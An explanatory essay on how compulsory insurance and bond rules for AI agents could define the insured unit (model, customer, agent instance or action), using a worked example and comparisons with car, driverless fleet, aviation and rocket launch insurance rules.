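# The insured unit in financial responsibility rules for AI systems

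## What a financial responsibility rule counts

A financial responsibility rule legally requires people or firms to prove in advance, through insurance, a bond or other security, that they can pay for harm they cause. Almost every American state imposes one on car owners, and similar rules apply to builders, banks and firms that transport hazardous waste. Several lawyers and AI researchers have proposed one for AI systems. The proposals are especially relevant to AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to plan and carry out tasks, such as paying invoices or changing customer records, with little human supervision.

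A legislature could require cover for each AI model, customer, agent instance or action. A developer (the company that trains a model and supplies it) may have a single model on the market, used by a thousand customers (businesses that deploy the model in their own work). Each customer may run dozens of agent instances, which are running copies of the model with their own tasks, permissions and memory. Each instance may take thousands of actions a year. The choice of unit affects who pays, how much, and whether victims receive compensation.

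### Why proof in advance

Liability law already makes people pay for the harm they cause, provided they have the money. A party is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how this affects behavior. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident like a $30,000 accident, because $30,000 is all they can lose. They will therefore take too little care and engage in risky activities whose harms outweigh their benefits. They also have little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily, since 70% of the premium would cover the $70,000 they could never have paid themselves.

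Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that care, h the harm and y the injurer's assets. Society does best when the injurer minimises x + p(x)h, which means spending on care until one more dollar prevents only one more dollar of expected harm. An injurer whose assets are less than the harm minimises x + p(x)y instead, so it stops spending earlier, and it stops earlier still if it has fewer assets. The problem is milder where courts apply a negligence standard, because a careful injurer owes nothing.

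Compulsory insurance closes part of the gap. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance the person expects to pay only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. Some people who should never have taken up the activity will then drop it. Insurance can also lead people to take more care, because cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the insured person's premium by $500, while it lowers an uninsured person's expected payment by only $100.

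That last step works only if the insurer can see how careful the insured is and adjusts the premium to match. If it can't, insurance makes things worse, because the insured now has less to lose. In Shavell's 1986 model, people with compulsory full cover and an insurer who cannot observe them take no care. His later paper concludes that a plain minimum-assets requirement may do better in such cases. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh assumed instead that care reduces the size of the harm but not its probability, and found that banning judgment-proof parties outright could then be the best policy. Both kinds of care exist in AI. Testing an update before release makes a fault less likely, and rolling it back quickly makes the damage smaller.

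Financial responsibility rules can also help compensate victims, since someone who suffers $100,000 of harm from a party with $30,000 ends up $70,000 short. Shavell suspected that legislatures pass these rules mainly for this reason, but he thought incentives were the better justification because lawsuits are an expensive way to deliver compensation. In one survey he cites, victims received only 42% of what defendants paid out. He also argued that such rules tend to do harm when a firm's victims are its own customers, who can take the risk into account when they decide what to buy. A business that buys access to an AI model may be such a customer, but a stranger whose bank details the business's agent leaks is not.

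### Insurance and bonds

An insurance policy or a bond can pay for a victim's $50,000 loss, but they differ in who ultimately bears it. An insurer bears the loss itself, apart from any retention (also called a deductible), the first part of each loss that the insured bears. In effect, it recovers the money from the premiums of all its policyholders. The guarantor behind a bond pays the victim if the bond's holder does not, then reclaims the full $50,000 from the holder. The guarantor loses money only when the holder cannot repay.

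An insurer mostly wants to know how often harm will happen, while a guarantor mostly wants to know whether the holder can pay. Guarantors often ask for collateral. A bond keeps the holder's own wealth at stake, which helps in the case that worried Shavell, where nobody outside the firm can observe its care. It helps much less with losses far above the holder's wealth. A guarantor that promised $100 million on behalf of a company worth $20 million would effectively be an insurer and would charge accordingly.

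A rule can also mix the two by requiring the insurer to pay victims from the first dollar and then collect the retention from the insured. The retention then works like a small bond inside an insurance policy, and no part of the victim's payment depends on the insured's solvency.

### Four meanings of "unit"

When people describe car insurance as "per vehicle", they treat four separate choices as one. For example, a woman might own two cars and insure both under one liability policy that pays up to $100,000 per accident.

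- The *duty holder* is the person or company that must show the cover. Here that is the owner, whoever happens to be driving.
- The *rating unit* is the thing the insurer counts to work out the premium. Here it is one car for one year, so the second car adds a second charge. An insurer that switched to charging by the mile would change the rating unit and nothing else.
- The *limit unit* is the thing to which a maximum payout attaches. Here it is the accident. Owning two cars does not raise the limit, and three accidents in a year could cost the insurer $300,000.
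- The *loss event* is what the policy treats as one occurrence when the insurer applies the limit and the retention. Suppose the owner clips a cyclist, swerves, and hits a van a few seconds later. If that is one accident, the cyclist and the van driver share $100,000. If it is two, up to $200,000 is available.

The limit unit in this policy is the loss event, but a limit can also apply to another unit, such as a year. Many business policies have both a per-event limit, the most the insurer pays for one loss event, and an annual aggregate, the most it pays in a year. If a policy had only the annual aggregate, the definition of an event would matter only for the retention.

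A statute that required "$1 million of cover per agent" could be read in several ways, with very different costs. It could mean that every agent instance needs its own certificate, that the premium rises with the number of instances, or that each instance adds another $1 million for victims.

### AI cover in late 2026

The United States has no general insurance mandate for AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most powerful models. These laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Compulsory cover is still a proposal. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommended it for certain AI applications and compared it to compulsory car insurance.

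The recent argument in Washington has been about liability itself. Eastland (2026) reported in October, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and that future fights would likely be over who pays. The same month, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described a House Democrat's draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Wider liability makes proof of ability to pay more valuable, since people who win a judgment against a company with no assets collect nothing from it.

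Meanwhile, insurers have been preparing to take AI out of ordinary business policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons (2026) points out in *Arising Out of AI?* that the definition of generative AI is wide and includes any machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses.

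*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) cites an insurance marketplace's count of 4,078 state-level exclusion records by 31 July, 2,369 of them in force. There were none in mid-2025. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests by April, according to press reporting cited in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

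These are counts of filings, and a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. A coverage lawyer told Carrier Management (2026) that nobody yet knows how broad each insurer's exclusions will be, though she expects rapid adoption. Insurers are also filing exclusions before seeing many claims. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported that the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date".

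A law that only required AI customers to carry "liability insurance" might leave them with a general liability policy that excludes AI-caused harm. That policy would satisfy the statute but pay nothing for the harm the legislature had in mind. The statute has to explicitly require the policy to cover AI-caused harm.

Some insurers sell that cover separately. In November 2026, Cowbell launched a standalone policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. Its triggers include an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or producing unsafe outputs (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, meaning outside the system in which state regulators license insurers and review their policy forms. Rosanes found in August that no admitted product filled the gap left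 by the exclusions, so a mandate that accepted only admitted insurers could require cover that firms cannot buy.

The other constraint is the amount of cover available. Specialist policies have maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per insured, according to CSIS, and OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 share-offering documents that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurance capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*) think insurers could reach limits in the billions by 2030 if they pool their data and build shared standards. Several of them work for companies that sell or broker AI insurance, so they have an interest in being optimistic, but they may well be right about what reaching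 those limits would require.

### A running example

The candidate units are easier to compare on one set of numbers. The following ones are invented.

A developer supplies one model to 1,000 customers. Each customer runs 20 agent instances, and each instance takes 5,000 consequential actions a year, such as making a payment or changing a record. That makes 20,000 instances and 100 million actions a year. Ordinary, unrelated errors lead to 100 claims a year of $20,000 each, for a total of $2 million.

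The developer also has a 2% chance each year of shipping a faulty update. If it does, 2,000 instances, two at each customer, each cause a $50,000 loss to someone outside the business. Many losses that arise together from one fault are called a common-cause loss. This one totals $100 million at once, or $2 million a year on average.

The expected loss from both sources is $4 million a year. Dividing it by the number of rating units gives the pure premium, the expected loss per unit before the insurer adds expenses, profit and the cost of capital.

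| Unit | Number | Average loss per unit, year without a faulty update | Average loss per unit, year with one | Pure premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | $2 million | $102 million | $4 million |
| Customer | 1,000 | $2,000 | $102,000 | $4,000 |
| Agent instance | 20,000 | $100 | $5,100 | $200 |
| Action | 100 million | 2 cents | $1.02 | 4 cents |

Losses are about $2 million in 49 years out of 50 and about $102 million in the other, so no actual year matches the last column.

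An insurer that charges the pure premium collects the same $4 million whichever row it uses, but victims' compensation depends on the limit unit. Suppose the law requires $1 million of cover. If that limit applies to the model, it pays 1% of the losses from a faulty update. If it applies to each customer, each customer's two losses total $100,000, well under the limit. If it applies to each instance, the law requires limits totaling $20 billion, while losses in the worst year are $102 million.

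The definition of a loss event can matter just as much. Suppose the developer has a policy with a $10,000 retention and a $1 million limit per event, and no annual aggregate. If each of the 2,000 losses is a separate event, the developer bears $20 million in retentions and the insurer pays the other $80 million. If the faulty update is a single event, the insurer pays $1 million, and the remaining $99 million falls on the developer, or on the victims if the developer cannot pay. The policy's aggregation clause, which says when several losses are one event, determines which outcome applies.

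### Three tests

A good insured unit should reward safer conduct, be something an insurer can price, and ensure that victims are still compensated when one fault causes many losses.

A duty holder's financial incentive to behave more safely depends on whether doing so lowers what it pays. A charge of $200 per instance encourages a customer to run fewer instances, but it encourages better supervision only if the insurer can observe the supervision and lowers the rate for it. Researchers disagree about how often insurers do this. The duty must also fall on someone who can reduce the risk. Customers can limit what their agents may do, but only the developer can test an update before release.

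The developer's own stake may be small. Suppose it has $20 million in assets and is liable for the whole faulty-update loss. Better testing that cut the chance of a faulty update from 2% to 1% would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year, but would save the developer only $200,000 of that. Contracts can shrink its stake further. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months.

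To set a price, an insurer needs a count it can verify and a loss rate it can estimate. The loss rate for the ordinary errors in the example is easy to estimate, because an insurer that sees 100 claims a year soon learns that they cost about 2 cents per action. The loss rate for the faulty update is much harder to estimate, because a ten-year claims record has an 82% chance of containing no faulty update. An insurer that priced from such a record would charge half of what it should.

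Real AI claims data are worse than that because the systems keep changing. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so last year's losses came from agents that could complete only much shorter tasks. Insurers also often do not know what they are covering. CSIS quotes a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, a London insurance trade body, which found that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI".

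AI differs most from the risks insurers are used to in its common-cause losses. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which can pass an entire defective run and turn one bad unit into thousands of identical claims. A shared model spreads the same problem across companies, and Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and judged this concentration to be the only genuinely new insurability problem among the hard cases they examined. Their evidence was mostly what insurers say publicly about their products, which may differ from what the contracts provide, but their judgment about concentration does not depend heavily on that evidence.

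In the example, a $50 million policy for the developer, at the top of the specialist range, would pay half of the $100 million. Separate policies for the 1,000 customers would have limits more than high enough to cover it all. But if a single insurer had written all of those policies, it would owe the whole $100 million in a year when it had collected $4 million in pure premiums.

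## What road vehicle rules count

An AI law could copy any of several road vehicle schemes, which count different things. Compulsory car insurance, the comparison Weil and colleagues drew, is one of them. The table shows three schemes from California and one from Britain.

| Rule | Duty holder | Rating unit | Limit unit | Loss event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cars, California | Owner or driver | Usually one car for one year, adjusted for mileage | Accident, with a lower limit per injured person | One accident |
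| Ride-hailing, California | Company, driver or both | Insurer's choice | Accident, with an amount that depends on the phase of the trip | One accident |
| Driverless fleets, California | Manufacturer | Insurer's choice | Manufacturer | Makes little difference, since one sum covers all judgments |
| Self-driving cars, Britain | The car's user or keeper | Insurer's choice | Accident, for property damage only | One accident, or several causally related ones |

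### Ordinary cars

Since January 2025, California's Vehicle Code has required liability cover of at least $30,000 for one person's injury or death, $60,000 for all the injuries in an accident, and $15,000 for property damage. The limits, $75,000 in all, renew with each accident, and an owner has to insure each car, so total cover grows with the number of cars and the number of accidents.

Premiums also rise with use. California's Insurance Code makes annual mileage the second most important factor in the price of car insurance, after the driver's safety record.

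Insurers can price this cover because drivers mostly make mistakes independently. An insurer with 10,000 cars, each with a 3% chance of a claim in a year, expects 300 claims. In 19 years out of 20 it will get between about 267 and 333, so it needs only a modest reserve for a bad year. This calculation doesn't hold if the same program drives all 10,000 cars, because their mistakes are no longer independent.

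### Cover that changes during a trip

Private car policies usually exclude paid rides, which left a gap in coverage when people began driving their own cars for Uber. On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver in San Francisco struck and killed a six-year-old girl while he had the app on but no passenger. Uber said he had not been providing a ride.

California passed a law the next year that divides a driver's day into phases. While the app is off, only the driver's own policy applies. While the driver waits for a request, the law requires at least $50,000 of cover per injured person, $100,000 for all injuries in an accident and $30,000 for property damage, plus $200,000 of excess cover. From the moment the driver accepts a ride until the ride ends, the minimum is $1 million. The company, the driver or both can buy this insurance, but the company must pay from the first dollar if the driver's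 policy has lapsed.

The scheme depends on the company's records of when a driver logged on, accepted a ride and finished it. The company has to share log-on and log-off times with other insurers investigating a claim.

Trucking law instead varies the required amount by cargo. Under the California minimums that FindLaw reproduces, a company that carries oil or listed hazardous materials needs a combined limit of $1 million for injury and property damage.

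An AI rule could borrow from both by requiring little cover while an agent only reads documents and much more once it can send money. The developer's or customer's logs would show which amount applied. However, a driver is in only one phase at a time, while one agent instance might be summarising a report and paying three invoices at once, so the required amount would have to depend on the task.

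### One sum for a whole driverless fleet

California treats driverless fleets differently. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, issued by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires a manufacturer to show that it can pay "a judgment or judgments" in the amount of $5 million, through an insurance policy, a bond or a certificate of self-insurance. "Manufacturer" includes a company that fits self-driving technology to somebody else's cars.

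The Vehicle Code requires a company that deploys its cars to the public to show $5 million in financial responsibility. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* adds this to the testing requirement, and the car's owner still needs ordinary cover.

The $5 million stays the same however many cars the company runs. That is $500,000 per car for a fleet of 10, $50,000 for a fleet of 100 and $5,000 for a fleet of 1,000. The last figure is a third of the coverage required on an ordinary car for property damage alone.

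These averages can mislead. On the natural reading of "a judgment or judgments", the victim of a fleet's only crash can draw on the full $5 million, whether the fleet has 10 cars or 1,000, but the victims of fifty crashes have to share it. So the cover is quite generous for a single serious accident but weakens as accidents accumulate, which they will as the fleet grows.

The permit fee rises with the number of vehicles. A company pays $3,600 to test up to ten vehicles with safety drivers, then $50 for each further group of up to ten. Testing 1,000 vehicles therefore costs $8,550 in fees, while the required cover stays at $5 million.

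The department revised both sets of rules in 2026. It opened the roads to driverless trucks of 10,001 pounds or more, began requiring mileage data, and gained the power to restrict a company's fleet size when public safety requires it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. It kept the testing amount at $5 million, the figure Autoblog (2014) reported from the original rule, although consumer prices have risen by more than a third since then. A cap on fleet size would prevent the same $5 million from having to cover more vehicles, but the department would have to choose to impose one.

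The two articles also cover different harms. The testing rule applies to injury, death and property damage from "the operation of autonomous vehicles", while the deployment rule refers to collisions or accidents. If a driverless car stopped in a traffic lane and fatally delayed an ambulance, the testing wording would probably cover the death, but a lawyer could argue that the deployment wording does not. Drafters of AI rules face the same problem, because much of the harm an agent can do, such as deleting records, is not what people would ordinarily call an accident.

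### Britain pays the victim first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 treats the individual car as the insured unit. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer has to compensate the victim, without the victim having to prove that the manufacturer or anyone else was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was liable to the victim. The insurer's liability is unlimited for injuries and capped at £1.2 million per accident for property damage.

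This would help someone whose bank details were leaked by a company's AI agent. The victim could claim from the company's insurer without first finding out whether the company had given the agent bad instructions or the developer had shipped a bad update. Under the British model, the insurer takes over the victim's claim against the developer, so a contract capping what the developer owed the company would not by itself cap what the insurer could recover.

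Recovery still depends on the developer having money. In the running example, a faulty update causes $100 million of losses and the developer has $20 million in assets. The customers' insurers could pay every victim and then recover at most $20 million from the developer.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle for self-driving only if a company of good repute and good financial standing takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The authorisation covers particular self-driving features and specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle may use them. A business that operates cars with nobody in charge on board needs a separate licence and must meet similar requirements to get one.

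The 2024 Act sets no fixed sum for good financial standing, so a regulator can expect more of a company with 10,000 cars than of one with ten. California's flat $5 million requirement does not allow this. However, a company can pass a financial test and become insolvent months later, and the test provides no money for victims, who still depend on insurance under the 2018 Act.

The British definition of an accident includes "two or more causally related accidents". This clearly covers a pile-up, but it is unclear whether it covers separate crashes with a common cause. If one bad update makes fifty cars crash in fifty towns, an insurer could argue that the crashes are causally related and that a single £1.2 million limit applies to all the property damage. The victims could reply that none of the crashes caused another, so each has its own limit.

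### Miles as a rating unit

Driverless cars have produced the best evidence so far on whether insurers can price coverage for an AI system's conduct by how much the system does. Swiss Re, a large company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to compare liability claims per mile.

The first study by Waymo and Swiss Re covered 3.8 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had no injury claims. They had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for privately owned cars insured in the same zip codes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that Swiss Re had to estimate how far the human drivers had driven, which weakens the comparison.

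The follow-up study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. According to Jang's (2026) summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, at rates 88% and 92% below those for human drivers in the same areas. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, Waymo's rates were 86% and 90% lower.

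With only two injury claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.29 per million miles. Even the top of that range is far below the human rate of about one, so the claims are enough to show that the cars were safer. They are hardly enough to set a price, because an insurer choosing one within that range could be wrong by a factor of thirty.

Independent research also suggests that Waymo's driverless cars are safer than human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. The study compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same places and years. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix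 but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for humans.

Crash counts are only a rough guide to claims. Jang counted 648 Waymo crashes over roughly 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026, or 5.59 per million miles. That is more than ten times the claim rate in the larger Swiss Re study, partly because crash reports include minor bumps and crashes that others caused. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported crashes changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

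Insurers have a standard way to handle thin data, called credibility weighting, which blends a group's own record with the average for all groups:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate, where Z = w / (w + K)

Here w is the amount of experience, measured in miles, and K is larger when chance explains more of the difference between groups. Z approaches 1 as the miles accumulate. Jang calculated a Z of 0.455 for Phoenix, which had 2.90 crashes per million miles, compared with an average of 5.59 for all four cities. The estimate for Phoenix is therefore 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59, or about 4.37. Even after 47 million miles in Phoenix, an insurer using this method would give slightly more weight to the four-city average than to Phoenix's own record.

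Pricing insurance for a city where the cars have never driven is even harder. For Miami, Jang's fuller model gave a 95% range of 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. Its central estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver were all well below the lowest rate in any city where Waymo had driven, which is a reason to be wary of them.

Software updates make this harder. Jang treats each release as a sudden change in risk, whereas the population of human drivers changes gradually. The mileage data are Waymo's published totals by city, which are not broken down by software version, so they cannot be used to tell whether a release with many crashes is more dangerous or was just used for more miles. An insurer covering AI systems would have the same problem if it received action counts without model versions.

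In July 2026 NAMIC, the industry body for mutual insurers, said that insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they can rate automated miles differently from human ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). This seems right to me as a description of pricing, even though the safety evidence is already strong.

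Miles work as a rating unit only if somebody reports them. Companies must report their crashes to federal regulators, but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so it was the only company for which IIHS could calculate crash rates. California's new mileage reporting requirement should help.

Where mileage data exist, miles are a good measure of a growing fleet. In the four cities of the Swiss Re study, Waymo's driverless total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to about 263 million in June 2026. At the study's injury claim rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would have about four injury claims a year, and a fleet of ten would have about one every 25 years. A per-mile premium would reflect that difference, but California's $5 million requirement is the same for both fleets.

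### One fault in every car

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026). Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. The fault was in their shared driving system, which might slow a vehicle and then drive it into standing water on faster roads, according to *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator.

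Another recall in June covered 3,871 driving systems. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes software with which a car could enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix.

Each recall notice shows how many cars one fault can affect, though neither describes a wave of crashes. If one in fifty of the 3,871 systems had caused a $100,000 loss, the total would have been about $7.7 million, more than a single $5 million sum could cover. Ordinary per-accident limits would have applied separately to each crash, but at $75,000 they would not have fully compensated any victim. An insurer that had priced the cars as independent risks would have faced all the claims together.

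A whole robotaxi fleet failed at once in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when vehicles from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of the city's roads. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. and that nobody was injured.

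Motor insurance would have paid little, since it covers injury and property damage, and the stoppage mainly delayed people. Other companies were also harmed when China suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles and shares in Chinese robotaxi companies fell, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. A faulty AI update could likewise stop work at a thousand businesses without injuring anyone or damaging property, so an AI rule has to state whether the required cover includes purely financial losses.

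### What carries over to AI agents

In the running example, California's driverless rule would require the developer to show $5 million of cover, or $250 for each of the 20,000 agent instances. After the faulty update, that cover would pay 5% of the $100 million loss, so a victim who had lost $50,000 would receive $2,500. Under a British-style rule, the victims would recover their full losses if each customer's policy covered this kind of loss and the insurers stayed solvent.

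California's record-keeping is easier to copy. A company that applies for a testing permit must list each car's identification number, licence plate and software version. Insurers of AI systems would need the software version most, because it shows which customers share a fault.

The vehicle itself is harder to replace as the insured unit for AI systems. A car is in one place at a time, which limits the harm it can do in an hour and the miles it can drive in a year. A fleet owner needs months and a lot of money to add 1,000 cars, while a customer can start 1,000 agent instances in minutes and shut them down before an insurer's annual count. Victims can read a car's licence plate, and police can ask to see the proof of insurance that California requires in each test car, but an agent has no physical body to carry either.

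Location also helps insurers set prices, because crash rates vary by city. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be its permissions and the kind of work it does, but insurers do not yet have decades of claims sorted that way.

A single company can quickly correct every car in a driverless fleet. Waymo could apply its interim flood fix immediately because it owned all the affected cars, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Many AI developers can do the same because they run their models on their own servers, but a customer that has downloaded a model must install the correction itself. Car owners can be in the same position, and Britain's 2018 Act lets a policy exclude an owner's own losses if they fail to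 install an update that they know, or ought to know, is safety-critical. The insurer must still pay other victims, but it can then recover that money from the owner.

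## What aircraft and space launch rules count

California requires $5 million in cover for a driverless fleet, whatever its size. Aviation regulators instead require more cover for aircraft that could do more damage, which they judge mostly by weight and number of seats. For rocket launches, the American regulator estimates the possible damage from each kind of mission and sets the required cover to match.

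### Weight and seats

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 785/2004* applies to nearly every civil aircraft that flies within, into, out of or over the EU. The airline or other operator must insure every flight, including those in leased aircraft. For aircraft that no airline operates, the law presumes that the registered owner is the operator unless the owner proves that someone else is. An AI rule could likewise presume that the holder of the account an agent runs on is the agent's operator, unless the holder proves otherwise.

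The limit for harm to third parties (people outside the aircraft) and their property applies to each aircraft in each accident. It rises in ten steps with the aircraft's maximum take-off mass. The amounts are in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, each worth roughly $1.40.

The European Commission (2008) explained that this approach reflects how an aircraft's weight relates to the damage it could do to third parties. An aircraft of 500 kg needs 1.5 million SDRs of cover. One of 500 tonnes is a thousand times as heavy and needs 700 million, about 467 times as much. But the requirement rises in uneven steps. It jumps from 18 million to 80 million SDRs at 12 tonnes, while aircraft of 50 and 199 tonnes both need 300 million.

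Operators also need 250,000 SDRs of cover for each passenger, plus small amounts for baggage and cargo.

The American minimums, set in Part 205 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Aircraft Accident Liability Insurance*), depend much less on size. Larger airliners need $20 million of third-party cover per aircraft involved in each occurrence, and smaller ones need $2 million. For passengers, an airline needs cover of $300,000 multiplied by 75% of the number of seats installed.

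The table applies both sets of rules to a full Boeing 737 MAX 8 with 180 seats, which can weigh about 82 tonnes at take-off.

| Cover per accident | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Third parties | 300 million SDRs (about $420 million) | $20 million |
| Passengers | 180 × 250,000 = 45 million SDRs (about $63 million) | 0.75 × 180 × $300,000 = $40.5 million |
| Total | 345 million SDRs (about $483 million) | $60.5 million |

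The American third-party minimum is about a twentieth of the European one. The section of the code that sets the American minimum has not changed since 1992, though consumer prices have more than doubled. Large airlines buy far more cover than either minimum requires, so the minimums matter mostly for small operators.

Mass and seats are easy to check. The maximum take-off mass is on the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, and an inspector can count the seats. An EU country that doubts an aircraft's insurance cover must ground the aircraft until the operator produces proof of insurance.

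Some of the wording in the American rules would also be useful for AI. An airline's certificate can list individual aircraft, list types of aircraft, or cover everything the airline operates. A customer with 20 agent instances that start and stop all day could use the last kind without filing anything new. The rules also forbid policies that exclude harm caused by breaking a safety rule. The insurer must pay the victim but can then recover the money from the airline. An AI policy with that exclusion would not pay victims when someone had carelessly broken a safety rule.

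### How much a rocket could destroy

Part 440 of the same title covers commercial space launches. According to eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the amount of cover in five steps:

1. The operator gives the FAA data on the rocket, its route and the ways it could fail.
2. The FAA estimates the *maximum probable loss*. For third parties, this is the amount that claims have only a one in ten million chance of exceeding. For government property, the chance is one in 100,000.
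3. The operator buys insurance up to that amount or sets the money aside. The requirement cannot exceed $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million for government property, or whatever the world market offers at a reasonable cost if that is less.
4. If third-party claims exceed the required cover, the federal government may pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today.
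5. Anything beyond that falls on whoever is legally liable.

In the second step, according to an FAA report to Congress (2021), the agency's software simulates thousands of accidents, works out where each piece of debris would land, and records the number of casualties. Each accident has a probability, so the FAA can calculate the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. It counts each death or serious injury as $3 million and estimates property damage in a similar way.

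The maximum probable loss is the smallest amount that third-party losses from one launch have no more than a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of exceeding. Two launches with the same average number of casualties can have very different maximum probable losses. A launch with a one in 10,000 chance of a single casualty and a launch with a one in a million chance of 100 casualties both average 0.0001 casualties. Before property damage, the maximum probable loss is $3 million for the first and $300 million for the second.

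When GAO, Congress's auditor, published *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), no launch or reentry had ever caused a third-party casualty, so the FAA had no claims to learn from and relied on simulation. The results still depend on some debatable inputs, such as the $3 million figure, which the FAA had used since 1988 and which a study it commissioned suggested roughly doubling. GAO concluded that the FAA's evaluation of its method did not fully address what Congress had asked for.

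The required amounts vary a lot even for one company. The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) for SpaceX's Falcon launches from Kennedy Space Center, which expired in March 2026, required $53 million of third-party cover for one group of Starlink satellite missions, or $160 million if the booster came down on land. SpaceX could therefore cut its required cover by two-thirds by choosing the less dangerous option of landing the booster at sea.

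The licence also set separate insurance requirements for flight and for preparation on the ground. A Dragon capsule carrying people needed $70 million of cover for a flight whose booster did not land on shore, but $235 million for the work before launch. California's ride-hailing rules similarly set different requirements for different parts of a driver's day.

A launch company gets no reduction in required cover for making a rocket safer if the maximum probable loss stays above the cap. The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) for Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, required $500 million of cover for flight, the most the law allows. If a change cut a rocket's maximum probable loss from $900 million to $600 million, the required cover would still be $500 million.

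The limit applies separately to each launch. According to the FAA, one licence can cover many missions and several launch sites under rules that now apply to all operators. An accident on one launch does not use up the cover for the next. An AI rule could similarly license a developer once and apply the limit to a smaller unit.

### One policy for everyone involved

A launch operator's policy must also protect its customers, its contractors and the government. These parties waive most claims against one another for their own losses, and the insurer gives up its right to recover from them. By contrast, British law on self-driving cars lets the insurer pay the victim and then pursue the manufacturer.

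Under either approach, an AI agent's victims would not have to work out who was at fault. But a shared policy would give the developer less reason to test updates, unless the insurer charged more for poor testing.

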